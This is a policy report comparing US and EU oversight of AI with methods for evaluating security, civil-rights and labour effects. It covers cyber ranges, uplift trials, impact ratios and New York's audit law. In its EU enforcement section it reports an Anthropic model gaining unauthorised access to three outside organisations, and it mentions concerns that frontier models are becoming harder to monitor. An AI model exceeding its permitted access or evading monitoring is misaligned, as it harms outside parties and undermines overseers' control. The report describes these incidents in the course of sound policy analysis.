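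Bowman also worries that one part of the department will reuse a model that another part reviewed for a different purpose. M-25-21 partly addresses this. It encourages agencies to share models, but it treats a significant change of purpose as a modification that can make earlier evaluations misleading, and it requires impact assessments to state when such a change calls for a new assessment. In practice, reassessment depends on the same officials who want to reuse the model.

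M-25-21 was still in force in autumn 2026, when Homeland Security aligned its rules on sharing AI with it. The budget office has since added separate rules for buying AI, which matter most for what agencies can learn about a model from its vendor.

### The civil liberties watchdogs

M-25-21 gives civil rights and privacy officials seats on each large agency's AI governance board but no veto. Small changes of wording can also reduce their influence. Homeland Security's old directive required the chief privacy officer to make sure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections. Now the officer only has to make sure that AI complies with them. This change might remove the officer's grounds for objecting to a lawful system that gradually weakens people's privacy.

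Outside the agencies, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examines counterterrorism programmes, and its members can read classified material. It is supposed to have five members from both parties and needs three for a quorum. Trump removed its Democratic members in 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reports that the board cannot open or close projects without a quorum, although staff can continue already approved work.

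Staff can also publish reports. In April 2026 they released one that largely praised Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, sometimes along with Americans' messages. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who said the report "should not be taken seriously" because it came from a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. The board's spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in 2024. Those rules may make the report legitimate, but without the missing members it lacks the disagreement that made the board's findings persuasive.

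Two of the dismissed members sued. A court ruled in their favour at one point, but Williams was still alone on the board in April 2026, and in November the dispute was back before the courts. James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies as well. Making a watchdog permanent by law will not make it independent if presidents can dismiss its members at will.

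The EEOC is better able to operate. It had three of its five members in November 2026, enough for a quorum, and Trump had nominated a Justice Department lawyer for one of the vacancies, according to Law360's *Trump Taps DOJ Lawyer To Serve On EEOC*. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. People who challenge hiring software usually have to bring that kind of case, because they can rarely show that anyone intended the software to discriminate.

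A Labor Department office protects people who work for federal contractors from discrimination. Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, said at a July hearing that the department had fired the vast majority of the office's staff (Freking, 2026, *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*). The strongest argument for having existing agencies assess AI is that they already have the experts, and it weakens each time an agency dismisses them.

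### Systems used for national security

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. For intelligence agencies' other systems, it encourages but does not require the minimum practices for high-impact AI. An intelligence agency could therefore use AI to screen job applicants without following practices that the Agriculture Department would have to follow.

The Biden administration covered this area with a separate memorandum, NSM-25, and a framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny for others. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded both in June 2026. EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. It also criticises the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

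NSPM-11 ordered a replacement. The White House gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for national security systems, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. The policy was to be as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Under that wording, it could keep nearly all of the same safeguards or very few. Testing would be easy to carry over, because a cleared analyst can check a watchlist program for false matches much as a benefits office checks a fraud detector. Public summaries of waivers would be harder to copy, since they might reveal what the system does. PCLOB could read the waivers in secret if it had enough members to start an inquiry.

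### What the Labor Department has delivered

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub was to produce regular analyses of AI's effects on jobs and workers, and to plan for outcomes ranging from small effects to very large ones. The administration also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages using data they already collect.

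The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* promises "an R&D lab to support American workers" that will combine public and private data on demand for jobs and skills, AI adoption and AI's effect on productivity. According to CDO Magazine, companies will contribute previously unreleased data, and labour unions will have a say. Private data could fill a gap, because official surveys may be too small to show a change in a single occupation, while a payroll company can see within weeks that insurers have stopped hiring junior clerks.

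The department still had not opened the hub in late April 2026, nine months after the Action Plan. Its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, expected a launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

The Department of Labor moved faster on training, publishing an AI Literacy Framework in February. According to the department, it signed an agreement in the spring with the National Science Foundation, which was offering up to $224 million to widen access to AI tools and training. The hub has also taken on some of this work. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes it largely as a source of literacy tools and hiring guidance, and the department has dropped the word "Research" from the hub's name.

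The statistical agencies already had useful surveys. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, which shows where adoption is rising. The monthly surveys of jobs and layoffs were not designed to record whether AI caused a dismissal, so researchers have to compare trades that use AI heavily with those that do not. These agencies are also open to political pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

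### Bills to make employers report

In November 2025, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a more direct source of evidence. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had, because of AI, laid off, hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left unfilled. The department would publish the totals. The sponsors of S. 2938 and its main rival thus agreed that the Labor Department should collect this information, whatever their views on testing models.

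Another bill, S. 3339, would require disclosure of AI-related layoffs, improve forecasts and recruit experts, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were still pressing for better data in July 2026. The Clarity Act went to a Senate committee and, like S. 2938, will lapse with this Congress unless both houses pass it first.

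Reporting by employers would be quick and cheap, but the employer would decide what counts as a layoff caused by AI. A company can blame a weak market to avoid bad publicity, or credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway to impress investors. A count of layoffs would also miss people who keep their jobs but do different work, which experts told Roll Call may be the biggest change. The figures would be most useful if statisticians could check them against payroll records.

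### A benefits agency replaces its examiners

Suppose a federal agency employs 600 examiners to decide 300,000 benefit claims a year. Each examiner handles 500 claims in about 1,800 working hours, or 3.6 hours per claim. The agency buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends approval or refusal, then cuts its examiners to 200. If they still check every claim, each examiner has 1,500 a year and only 1.2 hours per claim.

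M-25-21 presumes that a system for deciding benefit claims is high-impact. The agency's staff must test it first, perhaps by running it on old claims whose correct outcomes they know. They must write the impact assessment, have an uninvolved colleague review it, and monitor the system afterwards. If the agency wants to skip a step, its chief AI officer has to justify a waiver. The duties cover some of the system's effects and not others:

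| Effect | Who must assess it |
|---|---|
| The system refuses people who qualify | The benefits agency, before launch and during use |
| Refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group | The benefits agency, in its impact assessment |
| The system exposes claimants' private data | The benefits agency, in its impact assessment |
| 400 examiners lose their jobs | No one |
| Claims staff elsewhere lose pay or work | No one for this particular system |
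| Other agencies' products share the same fault | No one |

The assessment must include the savings, so the 400 salaries could appear in it as a benefit, with nothing about what happened to the people who used to earn them. The Labor Department could study the examiners but has no duty to. Under the Clarity Act the agency would have to report the layoffs, though it might attribute them to its budget.

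Even the duties in the first three rows leave the agency much discretion. It must consider unlawful discrimination, but M-25-21 does not require it to compare error rates between ethnic groups, the simplest way to find such discrimination. The Government Accountability Office or the agency's inspector general could investigate, but neither has to examine each new system. PCLOB has no role because the system is unrelated to terrorism.

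The staff cuts also undermine the safeguards. An examiner with 1.2 hours for a complicated disability claim will be tempted to accept the recommendation, and appeals will take longer if the same 200 people have to hear them. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

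M-25-21 arguably requires a new assessment at this point. It counts a change in the conditions of use as a significant modification if the change meaningfully alters the system's impact, and losing two-thirds of the reviewers seems to qualify. The budget office could remove the doubt by listing large staff cuts as an example of a significant modification.

### Seeing uses but not models

Supporters of a central programme object that these agencies examine a model only after its developer has released it. The agencies would have to find the Northlight model's bias against certain names separately in every product built on it. A tester with access before release could have found the bias once, while Northlight could still retrain the model cheaply.

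Defenders of the existing agencies reply that the fault may not matter in every product, and that other faults arise only in use. A benefits system might remove names from each file before the model reads it. The agency's own data might also contain a bias that no test of Northlight's model would reveal. Someone has to test each use anyway. The government is also a large customer and can demand information as a condition of buying. Under the later purchasing rules, vendors must supply documents describing a model's training and its scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

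This is a good reply for the government's own systems, except that the purchasing rules mainly cover political neutrality, so a vendor might supply scores for political slant and none for the treatment of ethnic groups. Agencies should ask for both. The reply is weaker for people outside government, because private employers have no duty to demand the same documents and the EEOC usually learns of a problem only when someone complains. Rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them, let alone how it scored anyone else.

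Early access to models matters less for the labour market, because job losses show up only in employers' records. Advance notice would still help the Labor Department decide which trades to survey first. For this, the department would need only a summary of CAISI's findings on what a new model can do, not access to the model.

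## The European Union's division between models and uses

American agencies that check particular uses of AI usually cannot examine the underlying model, and the testers who can examine it have no duty to pass on what they find. A single European Union law, the AI Act of 2024, divides these two jobs between authorities and requires those authorities to help each other. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most particular uses, such as hiring. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

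The Act covers any company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as France's Mistral AI.

### Why legislators divided the work

The legislators explain in the Act's recitals that they put models under the Commission to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model. If each member state supervised models itself, a developer might also have to answer the same questions from 27 regulators, who could reach different conclusions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the AI Office's role, with the stated aims of "coherence, clarity and effectiveness".

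The risks of a hiring tool depend largely on who uses it and how. The EU already relied on national market surveillance authorities to check products such as toys and lifts, and the AI Act extends that system to AI. A Spanish inspector can read a Spanish employer's records, visit its offices and consult colleagues who know Spanish labour law. The legislators classed hiring and worker-management tools as high-risk because these tools can damage careers and livelihoods and repeat past discrimination.

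The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. An intelligence agency's watchlist program is therefore exempt from the AI Act if the agency uses it only for national security, but the Act would cover the same program if the police used it against ordinary crime. The AI Office can still examine whether a model on general sale could help a terrorist make a weapon.

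### How the AI Office supervises models

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested their models and give companies that build on them the information they need. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this paperwork. The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on it. The harm may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

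The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would fall under the European duties but not the American bill.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or the number of businesses that use it. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months. The European definition is therefore easier to update as the technology changes than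 the one in S. 2938, which cannot change without Congress's approval.

Developers do most of the testing. They must evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 that explains how to do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

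- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Most of the risks on this list would be familiar to CAISI and UK AISI. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code leaves them to judge whether biased hiring or job losses qualify. Developers that do not sign must comply in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

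The AI Office can check what developers tell it. It can demand documents under Article 91, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer has obeyed the law or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert. Evaluators may use the model through a software interface or demand deeper access, including to source code, and the Office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

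If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). CAISI has none of these powers. Even in the EU, developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Office may start evaluating it only after the public has access.

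### How national authorities supervise uses

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, helps decide promotions and dismissals, or monitors workers' performance. It also includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. As under M-25-21, the model's size does not affect this classification.

The maker of a hiring tool, not officials, checks before sale that it meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The maker must also examine the tool's data for bias. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell affected workers and applicants about its use.

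Public bodies must also assess a tool's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. In November 2026 the Commission was seeking comments on a template for these assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Most private employers will not have to carry out an assessment.

A market surveillance authority can demand the maker's documents and training data, and can also demand its source code if other checks are not enough. It can order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market.

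*Article 77* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, use these powers indirectly. Before the Omnibus, an equality body had a right to documents about listed high-risk uses and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of its requests. It now sends its requests to that authority, which must obtain the documents from the tool's maker or user where necessary. If the documents do not show whether anyone has violated fundamental rights law, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The EEOC has no comparable right to ask CAISI for a test.

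The new procedure should help equality bodies with few technical staff, and the right to documents is no longer limited to the listed uses. However, a slow market surveillance authority can now delay an equality body's case. The body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and moved

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for high-risk uses were due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

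Most of the high-risk rules will not apply to a hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 until its maker significantly changes the design. For tools intended for public authorities, makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and change little afterwards. But replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, and few vendors can postpone that for many years.

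The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions cover critical infrastructure, regulated products, the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. They do not cover hiring. The AI Office is also responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform, which would probably include a recruitment tool built into LinkedIn. National authorities still supervise outside employers that use these systems. Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's sole responsibility.

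When investigating such systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The Act does not give it the same powers over models. The AI Office could therefore search a developer's Dublin premises for evidence about a hiring tool, but it would have to rely on requests for documents and access to the model when investigating whether that model could help make a weapon.

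Another change makes bias easier to detect. Testers often need to know people's ethnicity to find ethnic bias, but EU privacy law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to employers that use high-risk systems and to developers of other systems and models.

### One model inside a hiring tool

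Suppose in 2028 a Dutch software firm launches a tool that uses Northlight's model to rank job applicants. A Spanish hotel chain adopts it, and applicants with North African names get fewer interviews than others with similar experience. Several authorities can examine parts of the problem.

| What needs examining | Who may examine it |
|---|---|
| Northlight's model and its safety tests | The AI Office |
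| The Dutch firm's tool, including its data and tests for bias | National market surveillance authorities |
| The hotel chain's oversight of the tool | The Spanish market surveillance authority |
| The handling of applicants' personal data | Data protection authorities |
| Whether the chain discriminated unlawfully | The Spanish equality body and the courts |
| Jobs lost among the chain's recruiters | No one under the Act |

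A rejected applicant complains to the equality body, which requests the tool's documents from the market surveillance authority. The documents show that the tool is accurate overall but do not compare its results across ethnic groups. The equality body asks for a test, and the authority finds that the tool gives lower scores to applications with North African names.

The Dutch firm blames Northlight's model, but the Spanish authority can still order the firm to correct the tool because the firm, as the tool's maker, is responsible for the finished product. If the authority needs information about the model and cannot get it from Northlight, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must then pass on, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

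The AI Office could also investigate Northlight's model directly. A bias that spreads through hundreds of hiring products might well meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes effects on fundamental rights. But the Office has no duty to open an evaluation.

If Northlight had made the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, and the Spanish authority would supervise only the hotel chain. The authority could ask the Office to investigate the tool, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would investigate. If the Dutch firm instead retrained Northlight's model using more than a third of the original training compute, the firm would count as the developer of a new model under Commission guidelines, and the AI Office would supervise it in that role.

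### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

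On 24 August the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered the Hugging Face breach and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

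Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, but companies often run risky tests on models they have not yet released. If those tests fall outside the Act, the AI Office will have little power over some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

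In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

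The AI Office does not appear to have completed an Article 92 evaluation by then. In November, a group of policy organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament was still urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

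Many member states were also late in telling the Commission which office would be their single point of contact on market surveillance. Only eight had notified the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The figure may understate progress, since a government can choose its authorities before it sends the notification.

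### Criticisms and replies

Some critics doubt that the AI Office can judge developers independently. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues that developers still partly define what "safe" means and decide when they have tested enough. The November letter similarly objects that the Act's strictest duties rest on companies' descriptions of their own work. It calls on the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

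The AI Office can reply that Article 92 lets it run its own tests, so it doesn't have to accept a developer's definitions. Martino Lena's remedy, a public classification of the choices developers make, would still help because the Office cannot retest everything and needs to know where a developer stopped testing. The classification would not require developers to make particular choices.

Keeping national security outside the Act also leaves member states' intelligence agencies, which know how hostile states attack computers, without a formal role in the AI Office's evaluations. The Office can appoint outside experts, but intelligence agencies may be as reluctant to share secrets with it as the NSA is to share them with civilian testers.

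In the hotel case, the equality body can request a test of the hiring tool, but Article 77 does not let it demand a test of Northlight's model. Defenders of the Act can point to the 30-day rule and the authorities' duty to cooperate, which have no American equivalent. These should be enough to resolve a single complaint. To address a cause shared by several complaints, the AI Office could treat repeated reports of the same bias in different products as grounds for evaluating the model.

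Differences between national authorities could leave some applicants with less protection than others. A tool can be on sale throughout the EU even if the authority in its maker's country is short of staff. However, the authority in any country where people use the tool can act, and it can ask other authorities for help. The Omnibus also moves some of the largest companies' products to the AI Office, but tools that small firms build on someone else's model remain with national authorities. The postponement gives those authorities time to hire, but it also delays protections that applicants were supposed to have in 2026.

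The Act does not require anyone to assess AI's total effect on employment. If the hotel chain's tool treated every applicant fairly and let the chain dismiss half its recruiters, the market surveillance authority would have no reason to object. The Act's defenders can reply that it regulates products in the EU's single market, while employment policy belongs mainly to the member states. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already surveys businesses about their use of AI, and product inspectors would be poor judges of wages and unemployment.

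That reply is convincing about who should measure job losses, but the AI Office has no duty to tell labour ministries what a new model can do. For AI systems that the Office directly supervises, the Omnibus also limits the use of the information the Office collects to the purposes of the Act. Legislators could allow the Office to share short summaries of new capabilities, without company secrets, much as CAISI could with the Labor Department.

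## Can the same methods measure security, rights and labour effects?

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would use its access to a model to judge how the model might affect security, civil liberties and jobs. Critics of this approach argue that security testers examine models, while discrimination auditors examine decisions about people and labour economists examine workers and employers. Existing evaluations partly support both sides. Researchers use similar kinds of test in all three domains, but a good or bad score can be weak evidence of eventual harm, even in security.

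### Capability tests and the Zero Energy result

In a capability test, evaluators usually give the model tools and plenty of time, and often test it without its safeguards, because they want to know the most an attacker could get from it. To test hacking, the UK's AISI uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose machines and weaknesses form a chain of steps for an attacker to complete.

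One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The institute announced that result in April 2026 and then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path for the model to find. Its designers worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

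Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time the institute tested them, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
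| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both models tested their guesses about the network by experiment, and wrote or fixed the software they needed for the attack. No earlier model had worked this way in the institute's ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

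Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). By a similar calculation, Mythos's three successes in ten runs on the earlier range are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Every run attacked the same network, however, so the streak is much weaker evidence of how the models would do against a bank or a hospital. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert staff might have stopped the same attack. Even so, the institute got important evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, from four days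 of tests in mid-November, and nobody could get comparable evidence about wages so quickly.

### Uplift studies

A capability test leaves out the person using the model. A novice trying to make a virus has to work with living cells and unfamiliar equipment, and a model's high score on written questions does not show whether its advice would enable the novice to do that work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged success did not know who had used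 AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the confidence interval was wide, running from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though this interval also included no effect. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

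A trial using computer-based biology problems had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

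Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. An official who saw only the computer-based results might have overestimated how much those models would help a novice in a laboratory. The laboratory results alone might have led an official to conclude that the models helped no one, although a trained biologist could use the same advice better. Security testing therefore also has a gap between what a model can do and what happens when people use it.

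Uplift studies are also slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A government that waited for such a trial before every release would hold up models for months. Testers therefore need capability tests for quick decisions and uplift studies to check what the results of those tests mean.

NIST has published two drafts of voluntary guidance on AI evaluation. The first, from January 2026, deals with automated benchmarks, which, as Executive Gov explains, suit structured tasks with verifiable answers better than work that involves people. The second, SP 2400-801, published in November, deals with how to evaluate uplift.

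The same experimental design works for jobs. In 2025, researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or forbade 16 experienced software developers to use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the data probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most.

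Researchers could also use the design to study rights. A benefits agency could show an AI recommendation to a randomly chosen group of its examiners, then compare how often examiners with and without the recommendation wrongly refused claimants of different ethnicities. The agency would learn whether examiners correct the software's mistakes or approve them. Supporters of a broad programme could fairly cite uplift studies as their best example of a shared method.

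### Disparity audits and the impact ratio

Auditors look for discrimination by comparing what happens to different groups. The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. Group B's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by group A's, or 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 (four-fifths) as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would deserve investigation.

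The ratio can mislead if the auditor ignores the number of applicants. If the tool selected 6 of 10 people from group A and 4 of 10 from group B, the ratio would be 0.67, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 60 and 54 per cent, the ratio would be 0.90 and the tool would pass the four-fifths test, even though chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 600 people.

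The job's requirements may justify a low ratio, so a low ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. An employer with a high ratio may still be at fault, because its tool could select equal shares of both groups while rejecting group B's best candidates. To detect this, the auditor needs to know who would have done the job well, and employers rarely know this about people they turned down.

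### Face recognition: a rights test that NIST already runs

Face recognition is easier to audit because auditors know whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. The photographs came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

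The largest differences were in false positives, where an algorithm wrongly matches photos of two different people. For many algorithms, the rate was 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. When an algorithm compared one photo with another, false positives were generally more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. If a system accepted one in 10,000 white impostors, a hundredfold difference would mean it accepted one in 100 impostors from the worst-affected group. Differences in false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person, were smaller, often less than threefold.

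The algorithms varied widely, and some from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. In searches of one photograph against a large database, the algorithms with the most equal error rates were also among the most accurate. Developers and buyers could therefore reduce the disparity without giving up accuracy.

This work supports the case for a broad programme. NIST, a technical agency with no power to enforce civil rights law, measured unequal treatment on a scale that few equality bodies could manage, and did so by running developers' software without studying its inner workings. But the agency would have needed police records, rather than photographs, to learn which neighbourhoods the police would search or whether an officer would arrest someone based on a match.

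Evaluators can also test a hiring tool before anyone uses it. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used language models to match CVs under different names to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1 per cent. A security tester could run this kind of test on Northlight's model in an afternoon. The test would not show how a particular employer's applicants fared, because the employer might combine the model's score with other information.

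### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has tried to get evidence from real hiring. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check it each year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

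For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a posted audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law's narrow definition lets an employer decide that its tool does not count because a person has enough influence over the decision. An outsider cannot tell an employer with no tool from one that has ignored the law, so the 18 reports are a poor guide to hiring software across the city.

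A later state audit suggests that the city was missing violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the responsible city department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

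An impact ratio takes minutes to calculate once someone has the figures, so the arithmetic had little to do with these failures. More computing power or a copy of the model would not help the city find employers that never report. A programme like the Energy Department's could test the underlying models for bias, but somebody would still need the power to obtain employers' records and the staff to check them.

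### Can AI do the work?

Labour evaluations start by testing whether a model can complete a task without help, a question familiar to security testers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's.

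In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The increase is a clear warning that AI can now do much more paid work. A testing centre could also collect this kind of evidence before a model's release, since it requires the model, a set of projects and judges, but no payroll records.

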